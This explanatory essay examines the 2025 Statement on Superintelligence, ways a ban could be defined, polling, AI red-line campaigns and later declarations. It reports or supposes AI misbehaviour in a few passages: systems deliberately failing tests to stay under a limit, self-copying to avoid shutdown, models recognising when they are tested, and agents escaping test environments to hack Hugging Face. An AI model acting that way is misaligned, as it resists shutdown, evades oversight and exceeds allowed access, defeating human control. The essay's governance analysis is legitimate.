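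But Tegmark had changed the proposal. Ball observed that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system for advanced AI, and at the end he rightly complained that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. A licensing system could catch dangerous AI that falls short of superintelligence, but could also approve a superintelligence that most of the public opposed.

Ball objected even though he had told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years. He and Tegmark disagreed more about what would follow. Tegmark put the chance of doom above 90% if governments never regulate AI, but showed no calculation. Ball said 0.01%, and later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he did not consider the concept serious.

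### Should governments deal with present harms first?

The DAIR researchers had complained in 2023 that people talking about extinction ignored those AI was already harming. Castro made a milder objection, that governments should monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems instead of outlawing a future technology.

Ball also preferred to start with harms that had occurred. He said that in the US, companies usually release a product, courts award damages if it hurts someone, and standards gradually develop from experience. He mentioned lawsuits over physical harm that chatbots had allegedly caused, and thought the companies would probably lose some of them. He argued that officials who write rules before anyone has that experience tend to overstate the dangers and create unrealistic burdens.

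FLI did not treat this as a choice. In the same newsletter that announced the statement's signatures, it welcomed a California law requiring chatbots to have better safeguards against suicide. Tegmark also accepted Ball's approach for most technologies. People died in cars before governments required seat belts, and he thought society could tolerate learning that way. He thought it could not do so with privately owned hydrogen bombs, and he put superintelligence in the same class.

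Ball conceded part of this. He said that if somebody used an AI model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave the victims mostly uncompensated. He had already changed his mind once about such dangers. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, partly because he doubted that the next models would be much more dangerous. After OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned through problems step by step, he decided that the risk from biological weapons and cyberattacks had risen. He supported SB 53, a narrower California bill, in 2025.

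He still saw no convincing account of how AI would cause extinction. His change of mind shows that waiting for evidence can work when a danger appears in a weaker model before anyone gets hurt. The case for prohibiting superintelligence in advance depends on whether its dangers would also appear that early, and neither side could establish whether they would.

### Would a ban hand the lead to China?

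FLI did not say whether one country should adopt the prohibition alone. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that no Western leader would risk doing so, because halting development would help rivals in a new arms race. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar later announced an American bill that Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a permanent ban on superintelligence. ITIF (2026) raised a similar objection to the bill in September 2026, just after the announcement, warning that a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks.

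Tegmark answered that people were confusing two races. In one, the US and China compete for economic and military dominance, and whoever builds the best tools that people can control will win. In the other, which he called a "suicide race", they compete to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He argued that an American prohibition would take the US out of the second race and leave it free to win the first.

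He also expected Beijing to stop its own companies, as he had argued in 2023. This time he repeated a story from Musk, who had told Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country. Musk reported that the officials looked dismayed, and China introduced AI regulations about a month later. The story is second-hand, and the timing does not show that Musk's warning led to the rules. Harris offered a better precedent, saying that President Xi had personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

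Zhang's signature shows that at least one Chinese AI executive was willing to support the prohibition in public, though he could not commit his government. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who also signed, admitted that a ban by one country would carry competitive risks that supporters could not easily dismiss. This seems the fairest assessment, since competitive risk is a strong objection to a ban that only the US adopts but a much weaker one to a ban that China joins. The signatories did not have to say which of these they supported.

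### Would it concentrate power?

Ball thought losing to China would be bad, but he worried more about who would control superintelligence under a ban. He argued that researchers cannot learn whether such a system is safe through theory alone, so somebody would have to build at least large parts of it and test them under tight restrictions. Because the ban would stop everyone else from trying, that work would go to an officially approved group, perhaps run jointly by several governments.

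Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his original post, in which he calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Governments already have armies and police forces, and this arrangement would give them sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. He also did not trust the licensing system that Tegmark preferred. He predicted that workers and companies threatened by AI would press the regulator to block useful products, for example by demanding proof that a model would not put anyone out of work.

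Scott Alexander asked why even the arrangement Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Another supporter, Simeon, pointed out that governments routinely ban unsafe technologies without taking over their development, and argued that developers could prove safety before building. Zvi doubted that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and thought the realistic goal was reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Tegmark used the nuclear industry as his model. Companies there design their own reactors, but before they may start building, they must show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

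The reactor example addresses the worry about monopoly, since many companies can apply for a licence. It is less convincing on testing. Engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown because they understand the physics and can test the parts separately. Tegmark himself says scientists have no idea how to control something vastly smarter than themselves. They might learn enough from weaker systems to reach a consensus. If not, Ball's question about who gets to build the first superintelligence would remain.

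Ball said he would have kept quiet if FLI had proposed never building superintelligence. He objected to the promise to lift the prohibition once it was "proven safe", because he did not see how the necessary research could proceed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed that FLI included the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. A permanent ban of the kind Sanders proposed would remove the need for an approved laboratory. It would also rule out superintelligence even if scientists learned to control it, as Bengio and other signatories hoped they would.

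## What the proposed prohibition would cover and when it could be lifted

Turning the Statement on Superintelligence into law would require definitions of superintelligence, "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". FLI defined only superintelligence, in the preamble, outside the sentence that people signed. These definitions would determine which companies were breaking the law and whether the prohibition could ever be lifted.

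### What would the law forbid?

FLI has used two thresholds for superintelligence. The preamble requires a system to "significantly" outperform people on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release requires it only to outperform them on "most". The press release's definition would therefore cover a system that narrowly beat the best humans at 51% of tasks.

Neither version is usable without a list of tasks. Contract law might count as one task or as several hundred, and "most" is undefined until somebody decides how to count. According to Zvi, Tegmark argued that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restricting child labour was far easier. He has a point, because a legislator can pick an age and an inspector can check a birth certificate. A law on superintelligence would need a criterion that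 is equally easy to check.

The most literal option is a test. A regulator could choose 1,000 tasks, record the best human result on each, and forbid any system that beat those results on more than a set share of the tasks. But a company would have to build a system before testing it, and the statement would prohibit building it. The regulator could set a lower limit to leave a safety margin, though one large training run might take a system from below that limit to superintelligence. A company could also stay within the limit by training its system to fail enough of the tasks.

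A limit on computation would apply earlier, since developers have to plan how many chips a training run needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to show what FLI's prohibition could look like in practice. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of superintelligence. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual calculations by a computer) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². People could still use existing models.

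This limit is a crude stand-in for superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid a new run of that size, although nobody considers DeepSeek-R1 superintelligent. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is under the limit. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which makes it far broader than anything the signatories explicitly agreed to.

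The law could instead depend on what a developer is trying to build. The international protocol on blinding laser weapons sets a precedent by covering lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. However, a company could evade such a rule by hiding its aim, and another might build a superintelligence without intending to. To address evasion, Scher and colleagues propose a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, whatever they claim.

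The proposed treaty defines superintelligence as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the treaty relies mainly on its computation limits. These are probably the best of these options for a legislator, because a company can tell in advance whether a training run is legal. However, they would also forbid many harmless models.

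### A system that excels only at mathematics and coding

Jeffrey Ladish, who signed the statement, would probably not call an AI a superintelligence if it beat every living mathematician and programmer but was worse than an average adult at negotiating, diagnosing illness or planning a business. In a comment that Zvi quotes, he said the signatories meant AIs that can outthink people not only in mathematics and coding but also in areas such as persuasion and politics. The possible laws would treat the narrower system differently.

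| Rule | Would it forbid the system? |
|---|---|
| Exam covering "essentially all" cognitive tasks | No, because the system loses to ordinary people at many of them |
| Exam covering "most" cognitive tasks | Only if mathematics and coding make up more than half of the list |
| Limit of 10²⁴ operations | Only if training took more than that, regardless of what the system can do |
| Developer's stated aim | Only if the company describes it as a step towards superintelligence |

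Under the second row, a regulator could easily ban the system by accident. Mathematics and coding problems are among the easiest to mark automatically, so an official who assembled an exam from existing tests might fill it with them.

There is also good reason to worry about this system, since AI research consists largely of mathematics and coding. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone has AI that can automate such research, because they fear recursive self-improvement. Zvi's reading of the statement would let the company sell its system to banks but would bar it from setting 10,000 copies to work on a successor. The distinction is sensible, but it concerns how a company uses a finished system. Checking that would take more invasive inspections than checking how the company trains its models, and Scher and colleagues designed their treaty around training to avoid such inspections.

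### Who would decide that scientists agree?

The statement requires broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". Taken literally, this condition covers the developer's conduct as well as the science, so consensus is harder to reach than it would be on whether superintelligence can be done safely. Scientists might all accept that a method of control works and still doubt that a company racing its competitors would use it properly.

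FLI did not name the scientists whose agreement would count. Researchers at AI companies know the most advanced systems best, but their employers want to build superintelligence. Specialists in AI safety often chose the field because they were already worried. Physicists and biologists have fewer conflicts of interest, but most know little about how to control an AI system.

Whether a consensus exists depends as much on the risk threshold as on whose views count. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% presumably put the chance lower. If consensus meant that most AI researchers put the risk below 10%, they had reached it two years before FLI released the statement. If it meant that 95% of them put the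 risk below 1%, they were probably far from it.

Tegmark compares the statement's conditions to drug approval, which has a more definite procedure. In the US, a company normally tests a new drug on animals, then on a small group of people, and finally on hundreds or thousands. It then submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose officials decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They often consult outside experts but do not need their agreement. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its outside advisers had voted to accept the main evidence that it worked.

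A system like drug approval would settle who decides, but trials of a superintelligence would be hard to contain. If a drug turns out to be harmful, doctors can stop giving it to the volunteers, but a superintelligence that escaped human control could harm people who had never agreed to take part. Developers could test weaker systems instead, but Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be certain how a model will act in situations unlike its training. Drug companies may also create a compound before showing that it is safe, whereas the statement would not allow developers to do the same with a superintelligence.

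Climate science comes closer to what people usually mean by consensus. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks hundreds of scientists to review the published research and state how confident they are in each finding. Governments then approve a summary line by line. The panel published its first report in 1990 but did not call human influence on warming "unequivocal" until 2021. If consensus on superintelligence took as long, the prohibition would stay in place for decades.

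Climate scientists, however, were assessing warming they could measure, whereas an AI panel would have to make a prediction about a system that did not exist. When climate scientists are unsure, governments tend to leave emissions alone, but uncertainty among AI scientists would keep the prohibition in place.

Scher and colleagues come closest to spelling out a test for scientific consensus. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. These conditions would let scientists base their judgment on more than their own optimism. Under the draft treaty, though, the US and China could each veto lasting changes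 to the limits, so a scientific consensus would count only if both governments accepted it.

### What the 2025 poll found

FLI released a poll with its statement to show that superintelligence lacked public support. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It described "Superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and added that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

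Hardin's press release reported that 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. That figure combines the about 34% who wanted proof of safety and control first with the 30% who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The organiser's summary, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), mentions both groups.

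If the 30% never changed their minds, support for lifting the prohibition could not rise above 70%. If the law required a two-thirds majority to lift it, about 95% of everyone else would have to agree.

In a separate question, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed strong regulation. Only 5% wanted companies to develop advanced AI as quickly as possible. Based on this, Tegmark claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That is roughly fair if a race means maximum speed. But Bryson Gillette found that 16% were content for companies to develop superhuman AI at full speed or through normal business processes, and classed another 16% as ambiguous.

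The poll also shows why support for a single proposal can be misleading. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have backed both. Of the people who scored highly on Bryson Gillette's questions about what AI could already do, 72% wanted superhuman AI stopped or proven safe first, compared with 49% of low scorers. AI companies therefore can't assume that explaining the technology will win people over.

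### How the alternatives change the answer

Opposition to superintelligence predates 2025. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a 2023 survey of 1,118 Americans in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, the think tank that commissioned the survey, tested how much such answers depend on the choices people are given.

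The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 82% of likely voters thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show it could be controlled. This is close to the first half of FLI's proposal. But when the same respondents had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, they preferred standards by 66% to 21%. They preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

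In the survey, 57% of respondents wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was building it without any AI-specific rules. Support for an identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. Many people who choose a ban seem to be objecting to the lack of rules.

University and media polls from autumn 2026 also found more support for slowing AI development than for stopping it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave US adults four options for the pace of development. 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that people wanted slower development but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the US had to develop it faster than China.

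Supporters of a ban can cite higher figures. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported majority support for the Sanders–Casar bill, which combines a ban with a pause. In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters, this time defining superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it. The firm had asked a different question of a different group a year earlier, so this result does not show that opposition fell from 64%.

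| Poll | Date | Position | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI, or only once it is safe and controllable | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Do not build smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Ban more powerful systems, instead of setting safety standards | 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Ban them temporarily, instead of having no regulation | 63% |
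| Voter poll, per Common Dreams | September 2026 | Pass the Sanders–Casar bill | 68% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, per Mousicos | September 2026 | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |

Small changes in wording also affect poll results. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The gap shrinks if we count only the 38% in Quinnipiac's poll who were "very" concerned.

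*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an identical percentage for a different opinion, with 64% thinking AI was developing too fast. Someone can believe that without wanting to prohibit anything.

These polls are good evidence that superintelligence lacks strong public support in the US, but weaker evidence that Americans would choose FLI's prohibition over strict regulation. A law would need to fix the poll's wording and the alternatives it offers in advance. Otherwise, whoever wrote the poll could decide whether the prohibition ended.

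### Whose public?

These polls surveyed only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. FLI did not say whether American support would be enough to lift the prohibition. If it were, Americans could accept a risk on behalf of everyone else. If every country had to agree, a reluctant public in one country could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely.

Legislatures could vote on behalf of their citizens, as many do when they ratify treaties. That would work less well in China, which has no competitive national elections in which people could reject the government's decision. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, but these do not include public support. Leaving it out makes the treaty simpler to run but removes the protection for people who would object even to a perfectly controlled superintelligence.

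### Could the conditions ever be met?

A reader of Zvi's post asked whether any technology, such as fire, the printing press, cars or mobile phones, had ever met FLI's conditions. The reader suspected that the conditions were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The objection is strongest against the requirement for public support, because people came to accept cars and phones largely by using them, and they could not use a technology that the law had prevented anyone from building.

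Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technologies, but argue that superintelligence is an exception because nobody could recover from getting it wrong. They write that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, given that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere impose strict rules for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short, so they would prepare for a halt lasting decades.

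This is a sound reason to put the burden of proof on developers if the risk is anywhere near 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, as Ball does, will worry more about the harm done by waiting. That harm can also be irreversible, since a cure delayed by 20 years can't help patients who die in the meantime. In the 2025 poll, 58% of respondents thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

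The prohibition might also end before the conditions for lifting it are met. Scher and colleagues admit that a country outside their treaty, or a secret project inside a member state, could make it fail. World leaders would then have to weigh the risk of someone else building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

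## Calls for international red lines and shared principles

Governments could avoid defining superintelligence by forbidding specific acts. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked them to do this a month before FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence. Two declarations followed in March 2026, one from The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures, and one from a coalition of mostly American unions, churches and campaigners. Both cover a much wider range of issues than the Call, but less specifically.

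### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The organisers launched the Call on 22 September 2025, in time for the annual gathering of world leaders at the United Nations. The Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa promoted it in a speech to the UN, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025). The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" already working. That deadline gave governments 15 months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the organisers cite as a precedent, took more than a decade to negotiate.

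Four well-known economists signed: the Nobel laureates Joseph Stiglitz, Oliver Hart and Daron Acemoglu, and Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, also signed. Another signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, has experience of enforcement because he used to run the body that inspects chemical weapons sites. The Chinese company Z.ai signed as an organisation.

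The organisers offer ten examples of red lines but do not ask anyone to endorse them, leaving the final list to scientists and diplomats. They separate uses (what people do with AI) from behaviours (what an AI system does).

| Example | What governments would forbid | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Letting AI make launch decisions or critical command decisions | Use |
| Autonomous weapons | Killing people without meaningful human control and clear accountability | Use |
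| Surveillance | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Use |
| Impersonation | Deceiving users into believing that an AI system is human | Use |
| Children | Generating sexual abuse material or secretly manipulating minors | Use |
| Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with superhuman powers of persuasion | Use |
| Cyberattacks | Releasing uncontrolled agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour |
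| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop them | Behaviour |
| Self-replication | Building systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation | Behaviour |
| Termination | Building systems that people could not shut down at once after losing control | Behaviour |

Governments had already accepted some of these red lines in principle. The US and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and all 193 UNESCO members adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. UNESCO recommendations do not bind the governments that adopt them, which weakens that precedent.

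### How a red line differs from a ban on a capability

A red line prohibits a specific act, which is easier to test for than the level of ability that a ban on superintelligence would prohibit. A regulator can check whether a chatbot passes itself off as human by asking it whether it is human, thousands of times and in many different ways. A test for superintelligence would first need an agreed list of tasks.

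Some acts are much easier to define than others. A post on the OECD's AI website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, suggests starting with what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. Acceptable and unacceptable cases of "power-seeking" are difficult to separate, since an AI system may acquire more computing power just to finish its assigned task. Self-replication is a better candidate for a red line because it involves identifiable actions.

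Suppose a rule bars an AI system from starting a working copy of itself on any computer unless a person has approved that copy. A system that backs itself up to a server because an engineer told it to would comply, while one that rents a server on its own initiative and installs itself there would not. The regulator would have to decide less clear cases. A company might tell its system to keep a website running, and the system might start 50 copies of itself to handle a rush of visitors. Another system might train a smaller model on its own answers, producing a close imitation without copying any files.

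To test a system, the regulator could put it on an isolated network with a spare server and access to its own files, tell it that its operators will shut it down that evening, and see whether it copies itself. If it made no copies in 1,000 trials, the regulator could be 95% confident that the true rate under those conditions was below about 0.3%. But a popular system might run a million times a day. If 1% of those runs resembled the trials, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 forbidden copies a day.

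The result would mean even less if the system behaved differently during testing. Yoshua Bengio told governments in July 2026 that the most advanced models can recognise when someone is testing them, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international meetings on AI safety, would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, for example through rigorous evaluations or mathematical proofs. The OECD post concedes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot do this, and argues that in that case they should redesign their systems. A strict regulator might therefore have to forbid most of today's chatbots to enforce one narrow red line, which would go much further than FLI's proposed prohibition.

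The Call's wording creates a similar problem because it covers systems "capable of" replicating themselves, and so bans a capability after all. An open-weight model that can run commands on a computer can copy its own files, so a literal reading might forbid many ordinary programming assistants.

Red lines can also miss dangers that nobody listed. When OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their test environments in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, they arguably crossed none of the ten lines in the table. OpenAI had not released the agents, Hugging Face is hardly critical infrastructure, and hacking a company does not require an agent to copy itself. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, suggested a line that would have covered the case when he said that AI that escapes its testing environment is "too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international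 red lines on AI*).

Regulators can add a red line after each incident as long as people can recover from it. A ban on superintelligence would cover dangers nobody had foreseen, but only from systems above its threshold, and it would not have applied to OpenAI's agents.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the working agreement the signatories wanted. The organisers' own plan would not have produced one by the signatories' deadline either. Its last step for 2026 was a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing countries to launch them.

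The earlier steps also fell short. The organisers had wanted countries to endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February. They held a workshop there but report no endorsement. They then hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would define red lines. The UN had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety highest. Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, admitted in Geneva that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. The next Dialogue is in May 2027.

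On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched the closest match to the planned joint statement, a declaration calling for global rules on frontier AI and a regulator under the UN. More than 20 countries signed, including Germany, Canada and Australia, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). The US, China, Britain, France and India had not signed by then. In November, France produced its own text, under which seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, supported independent evaluations and promised ways to interrupt their models. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

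Countries had been discussing autonomous weapons for over a decade, so progress should have been easiest there. On 21 November they agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Two days later, at a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That would come well after the Call's deadline. By the summit's close, he was asking them to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

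### Could red lines work without the great powers?

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day at the Security Council, China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports.

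The organisers argue that red lines are the least that rival governments can agree on, because a disaster would hurt all of them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who leads the campaign, told reporters that countries unable to agree on what they want from AI should at least agree on what it must never do. The organisers point out that the US and the Soviet Union joined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War, and that smaller countries wrote treaties against landmines and nuclear weapons without the largest military powers.

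The landmine treaty is a poor model for AI. A country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer even if Russia keeps them, but a country that accepted limits on AI would still be exposed to a system that escaped from an American laboratory. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has not removed any warheads, because no nuclear-armed country has joined. Smaller countries have one source of leverage, access to their customers. President Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the French text's principles before selling in a market. A European Union rule like that could influence American companies without the US government's consent, but only in the systems they wanted to sell there.

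For enforcement, the organisers propose a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The design is reasonable, but they have not explained how to persuade the US to accept it. Their own precedents show that inspection matters a great deal. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme after joining it.

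Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries start with narrow agreements everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. The ban is probably the most achievable red line, but biological weapons are already illegal, so it would add little unless someone also checked the models.

### The Elders' declaration

The Elders published their declaration on 27 March 2026 with 16 signatories. Five are former presidents or prime ministers, and most of the others are AI researchers or policy experts. The signatories ask governments to regulate AI companies so that profit does not come before public safety. They also want a definition of AI safety that includes social, political and economic effects, and a more inclusive global dialogue on AI in which the UN has an essential role.

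The signatories name three urgent areas: peace and security, human rights and the rule of law, and the environment. In each they describe the harm without proposing a rule. For example, they write that armed forces are putting commercial AI into weapons "prematurely", but do not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons. The declaration has no deadline and does not mention superintelligence. The signatories call it misleading to claim that technology moves too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, or that international competition matters more than safety, but they do not answer these claims.

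The list of signatories is more informative than the requests. Bengio and Stuart Russell, who worry about losing control of AI, signed alongside Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman, who are better known for studying the harm AI already does. In 2023, people with these two concerns were arguing over which deserved attention. The Elders had also changed their emphasis since February 2024, when they joined the Future of Life Institute in a letter that grouped AI with pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate crisis as existential threats.

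### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

A broader coalition drafted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The economists Acemoglu and David Autor, who studies how technology changes jobs, also endorsed the declaration. The published text has 33 principles, though Dawn reported 34.

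The declaration's article on superintelligence repeats FLI's October 2025 prohibition with one small change. FLI's version requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", but the declaration says "can be done". The declaration's condition is easier to meet because it doesn't depend on how developers would behave.

Six articles deal with concentration of power. The coalition wants no AI monopolies, broadly shared benefits, and no government bailouts or exemptions from oversight for AI companies. It also wants AI development to solve real problems and avoid irreversibly limiting humanity's choices.

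The declaration has no section on work, although its preamble warns of a "race to replace" people in most jobs. The most relevant article says that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". The declaration does not say whether that means a vote in a legislature, a union agreement or something else, and includes nothing specific on wages, redundancies or retraining. A union and a conservative think tank could both accept it without agreeing on how much say workers should have.

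The main objection to using the declaration as a guide to law is that it is too broad. Its signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. One of them, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote beside its endorsement that the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy. Those provisions would probably be among the most expensive for AI companies.

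Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), describes the declaration as a "North Star" for a political movement, which is a fair answer as long as no one treats it as draft legislation. The organisers also wanted to show that the principles were popular. In FLI's *New Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely US voters agreed with the article on superintelligence and 9% disagreed. A larger share, 77%, supported criminal penalties for executives responsible for AI that causes catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children.

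Some of the principles are specific enough for legislators to use now. Companies would have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work and, before releasing chatbots, test them for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. These requirements come closest to red lines because a court could determine whether a company had complied.

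## The economists' statement of July 2026, We Must Act Now

A group of economists published *We Must Act Now* on 13 July 2026, four months after the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which contained little about wages or retraining. *We Must Act Now* calls for urgent preparation for an economic upheaval that AI might cause. It does not mention superintelligence or extinction, and it names no policy. That made the statement easy to sign but also put off several well-known economists.

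### What the four sentences claim

The statement opens with "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signatories do not define "radically", which could describe either a system that does a month of an accountant's work unsupervised or a superintelligence. The word "may" commits them to little, since someone who sees a 10% chance of such progress can agree.

"We Must Act Now" goes on to say that radical progress "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over "a vastly shorter time frame". A signatory who sees a 30% chance of radical progress, and a 30% chance that such progress would transform the economy, can accept both sentences while putting the overall chance of a transformation at 9%.

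The signatories do not say how they would measure the size of the change. British output per person grew by well under 1% a year in the decades around 1800. Long-run American growth is close to 2% a year, which doubles output per person in 35 years, and nobody calls that unprecedented. The economic historian Brad DeLong complained that the comparison with the Industrial Revolution was misleading because later waves of technology had changed more. He made the point when he reposted Noah Smith's refusal to sign, *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026).

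The claim about speed is imprecise too. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1840, so a transformation lasting 25 years could count as vastly shorter. The ten-year period in the statement's opening sentence applies only to AI's abilities, so a signatory could expect very powerful AI by 2036 and still think that businesses would take decades to reorganise around it.

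In the third sentence, the signatories list "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. Displacement means people lose their current jobs, which can happen on a large scale while total employment holds steady. The signatories do not estimate how many people would lose their jobs or who would receive the gains.

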